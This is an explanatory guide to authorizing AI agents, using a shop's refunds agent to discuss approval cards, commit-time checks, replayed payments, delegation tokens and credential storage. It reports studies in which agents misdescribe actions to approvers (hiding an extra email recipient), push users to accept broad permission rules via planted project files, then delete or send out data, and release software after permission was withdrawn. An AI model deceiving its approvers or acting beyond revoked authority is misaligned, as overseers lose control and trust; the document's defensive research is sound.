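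Four of the attacks came after approval: changing the arguments, using an approval twice, applying a reusable approval to a new recipient, and swapping the file behind an approved file path. When the approval named only a session, all four succeeded every time. Against ASU, none succeeded. The ASU result follows almost directly from the design, because the gateway executes its stored record. The trials therefore mainly confirm that the software does what it should.

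The trusted card matters when the agent lies before approval. The team used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, to make 609 pairs of one legitimate and one harmful task. They then had the agent describe the harmful action as the legitimate one. When the approver compared everything it saw with the task, the attack succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the card and 3% if the gateway did. The successes with the gateway's card all involved actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

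That approver was a program with perfect attention. The team also simulated an approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. With this approver, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with either card, but removing the explanation from the trusted card cut the rate to 0.05. The shop should therefore leave the agent's explanation off its refund cards. The order, the amount, the payee and the reason in the order records should be enough for the manager to decide.

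Approvers who see only the amount and the payee, the two details the European rule requires, can miss attacks when an agent does more than pay people. The team simulated a less careful approver who checks the main details and sometimes misses a difference. When the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks on the AgentDojo tasks succeeded with only those two fields on the card, compared with 6% with the full card. The shorter card left out things like an email's text or an extra recipient. For a refund, the amount and the payee cover most of what can go wrong, although the manager also needs the order number.

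### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers, giving each the user's original request and an approval request for one action. The test included 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions, some of which looked a little suspicious.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless actions refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's description | 0.30 | 0 |
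| The trusted card | 0.98 | 0.16 |

In one example, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent did so but also sent a hidden copy to an outsider, and its description mentioned only the boss. All 15 models approved the action when shown that description and refused it when shown the card, which named both recipients.

The low figure of 0.30 doesn't show that the models reviewed poorly, because even a capable reviewer can't find a harmful part that the description leaves out. Every model did better with the card, refusing between 90 and 100 percent of the attacks. Attacks that made a plausible change to a visible value, such as substituting a similar-looking account number, had the lowest refusal rate with the card, at 0.88.

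Many of the false refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the team had put text such as `<report placeholder>` in the messages. The card displayed this text but the agent's description didn't, and several models refused on the grounds that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Of 103 refusals of harmless cards, 88 were for this reason. Without them, the false refusal rate would fall from 0.16 to about 0.02. The flaw can't explain the improvement in catching attacks, because the share of attacks caught would still be 0.92 if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

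Hiding the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of these models. Hiding such explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, may therefore matter less when the reviewer also has a trusted card. It is still safer to hide them, because an attacker could write more persuasive text than the test included.

### Whether a second device helps

ASU puts the approval on the manager's phone, but the team found no measurable benefit from this in its experiments. They compared ASU with a version that uses a trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The results matched in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The three differences came from ASU's "allow similar" option, which the card version didn't have.

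The experiments couldn't have shown the main benefit, because the simulated attacker never took over the screen of the agent's machine, where it could have altered the card or pressed "approve" itself. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has stated that European payment regulation leaves the technical solution open and doesn't require the code to come from the payer's device.

The manager can approve the agent's refunds on her own office computer as long as the agent doesn't run on it. A phone is worth adding if she also uses that computer to run agents, or if she needs to approve refunds away from her desk.

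### Whether people read the card

None of these experiments involved people, so the rates of 0.54 and 0.03 don't predict how often the refunds manager would catch a dishonest agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command, so people may not read even an accurate request carefully.

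Even a careful reader can only judge what the card contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose Ruth sent the customer a replacement sofa yesterday. The card correctly shows 400 dollars, order A1042 and the customer's own payment card, and the manager approves a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The gateway could prevent this by adding recent replacements and refunds from the order records to the card. It would have to fetch them itself, since a compromised agent might leave them out.

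### Payment mandates, Microsoft's approvals and consent integrity

Several other projects also use binding, and ASU's builders don't claim to have invented it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies it to purchases. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller signs a record of the items and price, and the shopping agent then needs two signed mandates that contain a hash of that record. The Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy those items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. If the seller's record changes, its hash no longer matches the one in the mandates.

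The user approves a purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved. If the user won't be present, they can sign limits in advance and let the agent sign the final purchase with its own key. The companies that receive these signed mandates then check the purchase against the limits. Both sides get signed receipts, which they can use as evidence in a dispute.

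AP2 rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to change a payment's amount, payee or currency, but its sample approval card was weaker. The mandate identifies a seller by account number, while the card displays a name the seller chooses, so two sellers can look the same. The shop could make the same mistake by showing the manager only a customer's name. The shop can't adopt AP2 directly for the refunds agent, because the specification's mandates cover purchases.

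In April, Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, which includes approval workflows that can require a minimum number of approvers. A later design document for the toolkit describes action-bound approvals, which Kodathala and colleagues call the strongest outside design they tested. The design's digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and any failed check blocks the action. The toolkit leaves the approval screen and limits on repeated requests to the surrounding software.

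The tests found a problem with decimal numbers. Three of five samples would produce a different digest when checked by a program written in another language. The gateway could then refuse a genuine approval, though an attacker would gain nothing. The sofa's record avoids the problem by storing 400 dollars as 40,000 cents.

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents and calls it consent integrity. It requires that trusted code describe the real action, that the description include everything relevant to security, that the agent be unable to alter or answer the request, and that only the approved action execute. Weng built the parts that analyse a command and bind the approval to it, and assumes that every action passes through the prototype and that the agent can't interfere with the approval screen.

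Describing a computer command is much harder than describing a refund, because a short command can run a long program or hide its real content. When the prototype can't determine what a command does, it labels the command "uninspectable" and prompts the user. Weng tested it on 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, and 10.0 percent passed without a warning, all of them through programs on the prototype's trusted list. It labelled 87.0 percent of 28,798 examples of normal use uninspectable. With a longer trusted list, the prototype would interrupt users less but let more misuse through. In a smaller test, it blocked all three attempts to swap a command after approval.

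| | ASU | AP2 | Microsoft | Weng's prototype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ties approval to the exact action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approver signs the action | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trusted code writes the card | Yes | Required, but the sample card is weak | Left to other software | Yes |
| Keeps approval out of the agent's reach | Yes | Yes | Left to other software | Assumed |

The refunds agent has only four tools with a few fixed fields, so the shop avoids most of the difficulty Weng found. If the agent also had a general tool for running commands, an approval card could represent almost any action, and the manager would probably be unable to judge it.

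CIBA can also send the details of a single refund to the manager's phone, but it produces an access token rather than her signature over those details. The shop can still use CIBA if the gateway fills in the details from its stored record and checks the resulting token against that record before paying.

### When the facts change after approval

An action can stay the same and still have a different effect. Suppose the sofa refund specifies "original payment method" instead of card-7315. The manager approves it, and someone then changes the payment method on the order. The arguments and the digest haven't changed, but the money goes to another card. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls this stale consent and proposes a dry run of risky actions to find out what they will do.

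The gateway can avoid this problem by looking up the card before it writes the record, so that the manager approves card-7315 itself. Other facts can also change while the request is waiting. If Ruth refunds the same order by hand in that time, the agent's refund will be a duplicate, even though the approval is genuine and unused. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check again, at the moment it makes the change, that the approval is still in force and the facts behind it still hold. For the sofa, the gateway should check the order's refund history just before paying and send the manager a new request if anything has changed.

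## Limiting how long an approval lasts and who can use it

Checking the facts just before payment protects a single refund. The shop also has to decide when an approval stops working, and whether other agents can use it in the meantime. Five events can end the elevation for the 400-dollar sofa refund:

| What ends it | At the shop | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion | The customer has the money | The payment service reporting success |
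| Expiry | The clock reaches 14:10 | Nothing else |
| Use limit | The agent has made the one refund allowed | An accurate count |
| Changed task | The customer wants a replacement instead | Someone recording the change |
| Withdrawal | The manager changes her mind | The gateway learning of it in time |

Every elevation should have an expiry time, so that it ends even if everyone has forgotten the approval. Expiry alone isn't enough, since an agent allowed to issue refunds can issue many in ten minutes. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes an authorization framework that also limits the circumstances in which an agent may use its authority and how far it may pass that authority along. For example, an employee could let an email agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network.

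A changed task is the hardest of the five to handle. Suppose the customer decides to keep the sofa and accept 250 dollars. The approval for 400 dollars should lapse, but the manager shouldn't have to confirm again that the sofa arrived broken. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which parts of an approval depend on which others, so that a change cancels only what depends on it. In the paper's example, a user books flights for two passengers and then changes one passenger's date. The system drops that passenger's flight and keeps the other's. If the new fare is 120 dollars and the user's cap was 100, the system asks the user only about the cap.

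They tested this by changing permissions or facts just before an agent's recorded action. A system that reused old approvals without checking them acted unsafely in 702 cases, while theirs did so in none. Discarding every approval and starting again was also safe. But with at most four questions allowed per case, that approach finished only 25 percent of cases safely, while their system finished 91.7 percent. The team wrote the cases and defined the permitted outcomes, and the method relies on developers listing the dependencies correctly. A refund has so few details that the shop can cancel the whole approval if the order, amount or card changes.

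### Checking at start-up, at each call and at payment

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes how many systems fix an agent's permissions at the start of a session. An "allow" decision can then stay in effect after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the shop raises the agent's limit to 150 dollars one morning to clear a backlog, and restores the 50-dollar limit at noon. If the agent's software read the 150-dollar limit at start-up, it will keep using that limit until someone restarts it. A gateway that looks up the limit at each call will apply the change immediately.

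Checking each call still leaves a small gap, because the manager might withdraw the sofa approval just as the gateway finds it valid and forwards the refund. The gap is larger in some agent software. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands software kit run an approved call without rechecking the approval.

The recheck that Santos-Grueiro proposed in July 2026 addresses this gap. Its name is commit-time authorization, because it happens at the commit, the moment when a change becomes permanent. The payment service would check and pay in one indivisible step, and only if all of these were true:

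- The manager's approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it still hold, so nobody else has refunded the order.
- Any step it depended on is complete, such as the return of the sofa.
- The order, amount and card match the approval.
- Nobody has cancelled the case.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approves the refund, the order record changes, and she approves the refund again based on the new record. She then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. A service that checks each condition separately finds an approval in force (the first) and an approval based on current facts (the second), so it pays, even though the only approval in force is based on the old record.

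If separate services handle approvals and payments, the approval service can issue a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact refund. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step as the payment. But a reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws her approval. With a ten-second reservation, her withdrawal could take effect about ten seconds late.

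To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks on test services and changed an approval or a relevant fact partway through. The instructions told the models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which a model finished the task with an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
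| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, is missing from the table because its provider blocked many of its runs. Notices helped every model, but a status tool helped only the models that used it, and an approval can still end after the agent last checks it. When the service checked approvals at commit, no unauthorized changes went through. That result follows from the design, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

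In a test of coding agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew their permission to release software to its live environment and did not tell them. Without a check that the permission was still valid, the three strongest models released the software in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests, so the work looked successful. With the check, none released it to the live environment, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent responded to the refusal by releasing it to a trial environment, for which it had separate approval.

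The proposal adds little delay. Its software took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to reach a decision than a simpler authorization program, and added less than a millisecond on average to an operation lasting about 50 milliseconds. Changing the payment service and listing every relevant fact are larger burdens. If the shop forgets to list replacements, the service will refund a customer who already has a replacement sofa.

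### When one approval pays twice

An agent can make the same payment twice even if each token works only once. Suppose the payment service refunds the 400 dollars, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent's software treats the refund as failed and requests another token. The authorization server finds the manager's approval on file and issues one, so the customer receives 800 dollars in total. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*.

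In 10,152 trials where an action's outcome was unclear, agents using three families of models requested the same action again 39.8 percent of the time. The rate was 58 percent when a confirmation got lost, 46 percent after a timeout, and 24 percent after a restart or a handover to another agent. These repeated requests can happen without an attacker, since retrying is a sensible response to a missing reply.

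Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token. For the sofa, it would work like this:

1. When the manager approves, a permanent ledger creates one record for that refund and that approval, with one permitted use. Later requests return the same record, even if they come from a new session or a different agent.
2. Before payment, the ledger marks the use as "prepared". Only one request can do this, so two copies of the agent can't both go ahead.
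3. The payment request includes a key that identifies this use. If the reply gets lost, the software retries with the same key, and the payment service returns the first result instead of paying again.
4. When the receipt arrives, the ledger marks the use as "committed".

In Xu and colleagues' tests, this prevented every duplicate and took 0.92 milliseconds on average. An ordinary server ledger with the same records worked equally well, so the shop could add one to its gateway without adopting a new kind of token. But the payment service must recognise repeated keys, or a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second payment. The ledger must also recognise the same action when the agent words it differently, and it still missed 0.9 percent of equivalent calls.

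### Reusable approvals

A reusable approval deliberately allows more than one use. This appeals to users of coding agents, which may ask for approval dozens of times a day. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set up a rule allowing some commands without a prompt.

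The user usually chooses between approving one command and approving a rule that the software derives from it, such as allowing every command that starts with the same program name. The rule doesn't record why the user agreed, so a rule approved to download one test file today might let the agent use the same program next month to send private data to a stranger.

Yang and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, investigated whether an attacker could influence which rule the user sees. They tested Codex CLI and Claude Code with two models each, using 25 cases per combination. The user asked for something routine, such as running a project, and the attacker controlled only the project's files. The study had two stages:

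1. In the first stage, the planted files tried to make a broad rule seem necessary for the routine task. The agents asked for a rule broad enough for the attacker's goal in 58 of 100 cases. They never did so when the files were clean.
2. In the second, the researchers assumed that the user had accepted the rule and tested whether the agent would then do something harmful, such as deleting files or sending data out. It did so in 47 of the 58 eligible cases, without another approval request.

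They also measured how much else the rules would permit. For each kind of harm, they wrote 20 sample actions and had an automated judge decide which ones the rule allowed. On average, the rules allowed 56.9 percent of the actions.

The results varied by model. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 requested a suitable rule in nine cases and completed the harmful goal in three, while Codex CLI with one of its models completed it in all 17 cases that reached the second stage. In 14 of the 47 successes, the agent reached the goal through permissions it already had, not through the new rule. The attacker could also practice on a copy of the same agent, which is realistic for a public product but raises the success rate.

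No real users took part, so the study doesn't show how many people would accept these rules, though Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that many would. Yang and colleagues cite one defence, CapScope, which caps an agent's authority before it reads anything untrusted and doesn't let later requests raise the cap.

The shop can do better than "always allow" because a refund has a recipient and an amount. Suppose 30 customers bought a faulty lamp and each is owed 80 dollars. The manager could approve the refunds in three ways:

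| Approval | Requests to the manager | Most the agent can pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each refund separately | 30 | 2,400 dollars |
| "Always allow large refunds" | 1 | No limit |
| 80 dollars for each of 30 listed orders, to the original cards, until Friday | 1 | 2,400 dollars |

The third option is as convenient as the second and has the same maximum loss as the first. If someone misleads the agent on Wednesday, it still can't pay a new recipient or spend more than 80 dollars per order. After Friday, it can't use the approval at all. But the manager has to check the list once, and the shop has to build a page that shows it clearly.

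The gateway also has to enforce the total when several refunds run at once. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving each payment against both the individual limit and the total before issuing a single-use credential for it, so that two refunds can't both use the last 80 dollars. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme for grouped approvals, the manager could correct one customer's card without reopening the other 29 refunds.

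General command-line tools are harder to limit this way, so a one-time approval is usually safer for them. A reusable rule should cover only an exact command that reads nothing private and has no lasting effects.

### Giving a sub-agent less authority

While the refunds agent works on the sofa refund, its token includes `refunds:large`. If the agent passed that token to the sub-agent that examines photographs, a misleading photograph could reach an agent authorized to make large refunds.

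Muruaga proposes that infrastructure, not the parent agent, should calculate what a sub-agent may do. For two sets of limits, it combines permitted resources (R), actions (A), kinds of data (D) and prohibited combinations of actions (X):

```text
result = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)
```

A sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both its parent's authority and its own role, but it must follow every prohibition in either. Anything the parent has spent counts against the sub-agent's budget, so starting ten sub-agents doesn't create ten new budgets.

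With the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, the sofa case could go like this. The names and times are illustrative.

1. The refunds agent has a token that lets it act for the refunds manager until 14:10.
2. At 14:08, its software sends the authorization server that token as the `subject_token`, which identifies the person the request is for. It also sends an `actor_token` identifying the photo sub-agent, and asks only for `photos:read`, which the shop defines as a small part of `messages:read`.
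3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy, and issues a new token for the photo store.

The main contents of the new token would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "refunds-manager",
  "aud": "https://photos.shop.example",
  "scope": "photos:read",
  "case": "case-2208",
  "exp": 1796393400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "photo-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refunds-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the photo sub-agent, which is acting now, and the inner one names the refunds agent, which acted before it. The `exp` value is 14:10 written as a count of seconds, and `case` is a field the shop added. If the sub-agent sends this token to the payment service, the service will reject it.

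The inner name is useful to an accountant but doesn't affect access. According to the IETF draft *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a service following RFC 8693 should consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields. The token also doesn't show what limits applied at each handover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, would add a signed record of those limits, require the limits at each handover to be no broader than those at the one before, and let the server pause to ask the user. Their draft expires on 8 December 2026 unless they renew it.

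*AI Identity* reports that no production-ready standard lets every service trace a longer chain of delegation back to the person who started it. Surapani and colleagues caution that support for narrowing authority at each step comes from a few early proposals, not a settled consensus. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting sub-agents create more agents.

### When the parent's approval ends

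Suppose the server had given the photo sub-agent's token the usual ten minutes, until 14:18, and the manager took the case back at 14:09. The refunds agent would lose its authority, but the sub-agent could keep reading photographs for nine more minutes. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. A system can pass on a revocation, but the standard doesn't require it to.

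Refresh tokens could make the problem last much longer. RFC 8693 says that a server typically won't issue them when it exchanges one temporary credential for another, but it allows them for work that continues after the user has left. The shop should never issue a refresh token for a sub-agent.

Setting the sub-agent's token to expire no later than its parent's, as in the example, limits the delay but doesn't fully solve the problem. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposed token system for agents, checks every link from the sub-agent's token back to the original grant before each use, without relying on earlier results. The token works only if every link is valid at that moment. The sub-agent in the example would lose access at 14:09, but the system would need to run an extra check whenever the sub-agent opens a photograph.

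A short expiry is probably enough for photographs. If a sub-agent could pay customers, the shop should check the whole chain each time and make the two agents share one allowance. In CapLease, creating a sub-agent's permission uses up or reserves part of the parent's permission, so the two agents can't both spend the same 400 dollars.

### Permitted calls that add up to an unapproved result

Suppose the sofa cost 400 dollars and the agent refunded all of it with the manager's approval. The next day the customer reports a missing cushion, and the agent refunds another 50 dollars under its standing limit. The agent had authority for each refund, but nobody approved refunding a total of 450 dollars on a 400-dollar sofa.

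An agent can also leak information by combining calls, such as reading a private file and then emailing an outsider. To prevent this, Muruaga's system keeps a history of each session and refuses any call that would complete a prohibited combination. It can also prohibit longer sequences, which catches an agent that first copies the file somewhere else.

Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's call directly into an agent's work, so the result didn't depend on whether the model could be fooled. Across four kinds of simulated work, attempts to send data out succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the system and never with it. But the system also lowered the agents' task completion rate, by 13.9 percentage points when it refused everything that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could give approval.

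The list of prohibited combinations also has to be complete. In another benchmark, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair from the list let 39.9 percent succeed. The system doesn't check the details of individual calls, so it wouldn't detect that 400 and 50 dollars together exceed the price of the sofa.

Agents can also combine their permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes collusion between phone apps, in which one app reads login details and passes them to another that has internet access. At the shop, the photo sub-agent can't send messages, but it could read an address on a parcel label and pass it to the refunds agent, which can send them. The history therefore has to record how information moves from one agent to the next, as Ji and colleagues' system does.

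The history of an agent's actions also has to last longer than a session. Muruaga's system starts a new history each session, so an attacker can evade its checks by reading a file in one session and sending it in the next. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) warns that an attacker may plant text in an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect. The shop's gateway should therefore keep a permanent total of each order's refunds, both small and approved, from every agent, and refuse any refund that would push the total above what the customer paid.

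## Storing and rotating credentials

The approval for the sofa refund ends once the customer has the money, but the gateway keeps its payment credential for later refunds. The agent has access tokens for calling the gateway and a certificate that proves its identity. A thief could copy any of these, and the damage would depend on what the stolen credential allows and how long it keeps working.

### Where each credential sits

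| Credential | Where it sits | Who can read it | When it stops working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static API key | A settings file, or the program's code | Anyone who can open the file, and the model if the key enters its context | When somebody cancels it |
| Vaulted secret | An encrypted store, and briefly the memory of the program that fetches it | The store's administrators and the programs they approve | When somebody replaces it, or on a schedule |
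| Certificate and private key | The agent's machine, ideally with the key in protected hardware | Anyone may read the certificate, but only the agent's software should be able to use the key | On the date in the certificate |
| Refresh token | The agent software's storage | That software and the authorization server | After days or months, or on revocation |
| Access token for one task | The memory of the agent's software | That software and the service it calls | After minutes, or after one use |

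A vault is a service that encrypts secrets and releases them only to approved programs. Moving an API key into a vault reduces the number of people and programs that can read it but doesn't change the key's permissions. A program has to prove its identity to the vault, and workload attestation lets it do so without another stored secret.

Without such a store, keys easily end up in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in start-up scripts, project settings and configuration files that every account on the machine could read.

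An agent sends an API key or access token with each request, so any program that handles the request can copy it. A certificate's private key can stay where it is stored, because the agent's software uses it only to sign messages.

### What a broker prevents

The software around a model often keeps the model's context, which is the text it works from during a task. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how copies of an API key that a user pastes into a chat can end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. If Ruth pasted a key and then deleted her message, the other copies would remain, so the shop would have to cancel the key.

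A credential broker attaches the credential outside the model's context. For a 40-dollar refund, it would work like this:

1. The model chooses the refund tool and supplies the order number and amount.
2. The agent's software sends the call to the broker and names the connection it needs, such as "payments".
3. The broker checks that the agent may use that connection and that the request is going to the payment service's real address.
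4. The broker adds the key and forwards the request.
5. The broker returns the payment service's answer, without the key.

In *Caging the Agents*, the broker is a small program that runs beside each agent and also limits the rate, size and destination of that agent's requests. The shop's gateway already sits between the agent and the payment service, so it can serve as the broker.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran code in the environment where its agents work and searched for the credential in the program's settings, in 12 places where software commonly stores credentials, and in the replies from three test sites that repeat whatever they receive. They didn't find it, but a request to GitHub succeeded without the code ever having the credential. The successful request matters because an environment with no network access would also have leaked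 nothing. All 16 checks gave the result the team had specified in advance, but the team didn't test what happens if a service redirects the request or an attacker takes over the destination.

One other connection failed because the broker put the key in a header, but the service required it in the web address. The key didn't leak, but the failure shows that storing credentials centrally doesn't ensure they are configured correctly.

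The broker also can't check why the agent made a request. If a customer's message tricks the agent into refunding 45 dollars, the broker attaches the key just as it would for a legitimate refund. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats out of 25, before and after adding a broker. The score for pasted secrets fell from 25 to 4 and the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12, but the score for connections with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the team's own judgments, but the small improvement for excessive permissions is expected because a broker doesn't change what the key permits.

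A broker still limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who controls only the agent has to go through the gateway, with its 50-dollar limit, and loses access when the shop disconnects the agent. An attacker who stole the payment key could call the payment service from anywhere and ignore that limit.

A broker has the drawback of keeping many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets its customers had stored, and advised them to replace their credentials.

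### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any point in its life, and nobody notices. On average, the credential will keep working for half its lifetime:

```text
90-day key:       90 days / 2    = 45 days
one-hour token:   60 minutes / 2 = 30 minutes
```

The first exposure, at 45 days, is 2,160 times as long as the second, at 30 minutes, but the difference in money is smaller because a thief can work quickly. If the stolen credential allows small refunds through the gateway, the shop's limit of 1,000 dollars a day also limits the thief. The shop could lose 45,000 dollars over the 45 days, compared with 1,000 in the 30 minutes, or 2,000 if the half hour spans midnight.

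The calculation changes if the shop notices the theft and cancels the credential. With a lifetime of L days and detection after D days, where D is no longer than L, the average exposure is:

```text
D - D²/(2L)

L = 90, D = 7:   7 - 49/180 = 6.7 days
```

Without scheduled rotation, the exposure would last seven days, so replacing the key every 90 days shortens it by only about six and a half hours. Scheduled rotation mainly helps with thefts that nobody detects.

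### Refresh tokens

A thief who takes a refresh token along with the one-hour access token can keep requesting new access tokens. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, the average exposure is back to 45 days. Any other credential that can obtain tokens, such as the refunds agent's certificate with its private key, carries the same risk until it expires. The shop should therefore base its exposure estimate on the longest-lived credential that can obtain new tokens.

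OAuth offers some protection, because a program with its own credential must authenticate before it can use a refresh token. This doesn't help if the program keeps the credential and the token in the same folder.

Another defence is to make each refresh token work only once. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance for login systems used in research, calls this refresh-token rotation. Each time the agent's software uses a refresh token, the authorization server returns a new one. If a thief uses the token first, the agent's software will later present a token that the server has already accepted. The server can treat this as a sign of theft and cancel both copies. An agent that renews its token every hour would reveal the theft within about an hour.

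The method fails if the real agent has stopped running, since nobody else will present the old token. It can also cause a false alarm if the server's reply gets lost, because the agent's software may retry with the old token and lock itself out.

In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, the draft of NIST's token guidance, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) point out that refresh tokens let a provider cut off access by refusing to renew it, without having to make every access token revocable. For refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, they recommend extra controls such as registering the device and detecting suspicious use.

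An unattended agent also needs advance notice of when its access will end, or it may stop partway through an overnight task. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, proposes a way for the authorization server to send the client the expiration times of its refresh token and the user's authorization.

### When the thief can read the replacement

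The 45-day estimate assumes that the thief copied the key once and left. If the thief can still read the file or vault where the shop puts the new key, rotation interrupts the theft only until the thief reads it again. The exposure then lasts until the shop removes the thief's access, whether its keys last 90 days or one day. After a break-in, the shop should block the thief's way in before it distributes replacements, or replace everything again afterwards.

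The same problem can affect temporary credentials. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lets companies run agents in the cloud and includes a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm BeyondTrust found two flaws in a helper that installs software packages in the sandbox. An attacker who controlled a package's name could run commands there. The researchers used the first flaw to do this and read the sandbox's temporary cloud credentials.

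The credentials were at risk only if text that an attacker could influence reached the helper, the customer used a vulnerable version, and the sandbox had a cloud role attached. The sandbox's isolation held, but the attacker could have used the credentials for anything the role permitted. According to Mascellino, that use could have looked like normal activity in the logs.

Amazon fixed the first flaw, but BeyondTrust found a way around the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), the July bulletin on the second flaw, tells customers to upgrade, or at least to keep untrusted and model-generated text away from the helper. BeyondTrust also recommends attaching no role to a sandbox that doesn't need cloud access, and a role with narrow permissions to one that does. Following that advice would also limit the damage from similar flaws. A thief who copies the credentials and leaves can't use them after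 they expire, but one who can still run commands in the sandbox could probably read the next set.

### Tokens that work only with a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. IDPro, an association for identity professionals, describes these as usable by anyone who has them. A sender-constrained token works only for the client that received it, because the client must also prove that it has a particular private key.

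One way to do this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in RFC 9449. For the refunds agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It requests an access token and signs the request's proof with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each call to the gateway, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
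4. The gateway checks that the proof is recent, that it matches this call and token, and that the key that signed it matches the fingerprint.

The signed part of a proof might contain:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://gateway.shop.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796393280,
  "jti": "proof-58213",
  "ath": "HASH_OF_ACCESS_TOKEN"
}
```

The first two fields give the request's method and address, and `iat` gives the time. Each proof has a different `jti` value, so the gateway can reject a reused proof. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a new proof without the private key.

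With mutual TLS, defined for OAuth in RFC 8705, the client and service instead present certificates to each other when they open an encrypted connection, and the token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate. This could be convenient because the refunds agent already has a certificate. However, companies often put equipment between a client and a service, and if that equipment ends the encrypted connection, the service no longer sees the client's certificate directly. DPoP avoids this problem because its proof is sent inside the request.

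Either method can also protect a refresh token, which restores most of the benefit of one-hour access tokens. Neither helps if the thief also copies the private key, so the key should be kept in hardware that won't export it. Even then, an attacker who controls the agent's software can use the hardware to sign. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the request body, which contains the order and amount, so the shop still needs to tie the manager's approval to the exact refund.

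AARC notes that binding a token to one client can make delegation harder. For the shop this is mostly an advantage, because the refunds agent can't simply hand its token to the photo sub-agent, which has to get its own, narrower token.

### Replacing a key without an outage

Some outside services accept only a static key. Suppose the payment service is one of them, and the gateway has been using key A. The shop would replace it in six steps:

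1. **Create.** An administrator creates key B, while key A still works.
2. **Distribute.** She puts key B in the vault and makes every live copy of the gateway load it.
3. **Confirm.** She checks the payment service's log to make sure that real refunds are using key B and that nothing still uses key A.
4. **Disable.** She switches key A off but doesn't delete it.
5. **Watch.** She looks for failed payments, including those from jobs that run only occasionally.
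6. **Delete.** She removes key A permanently.

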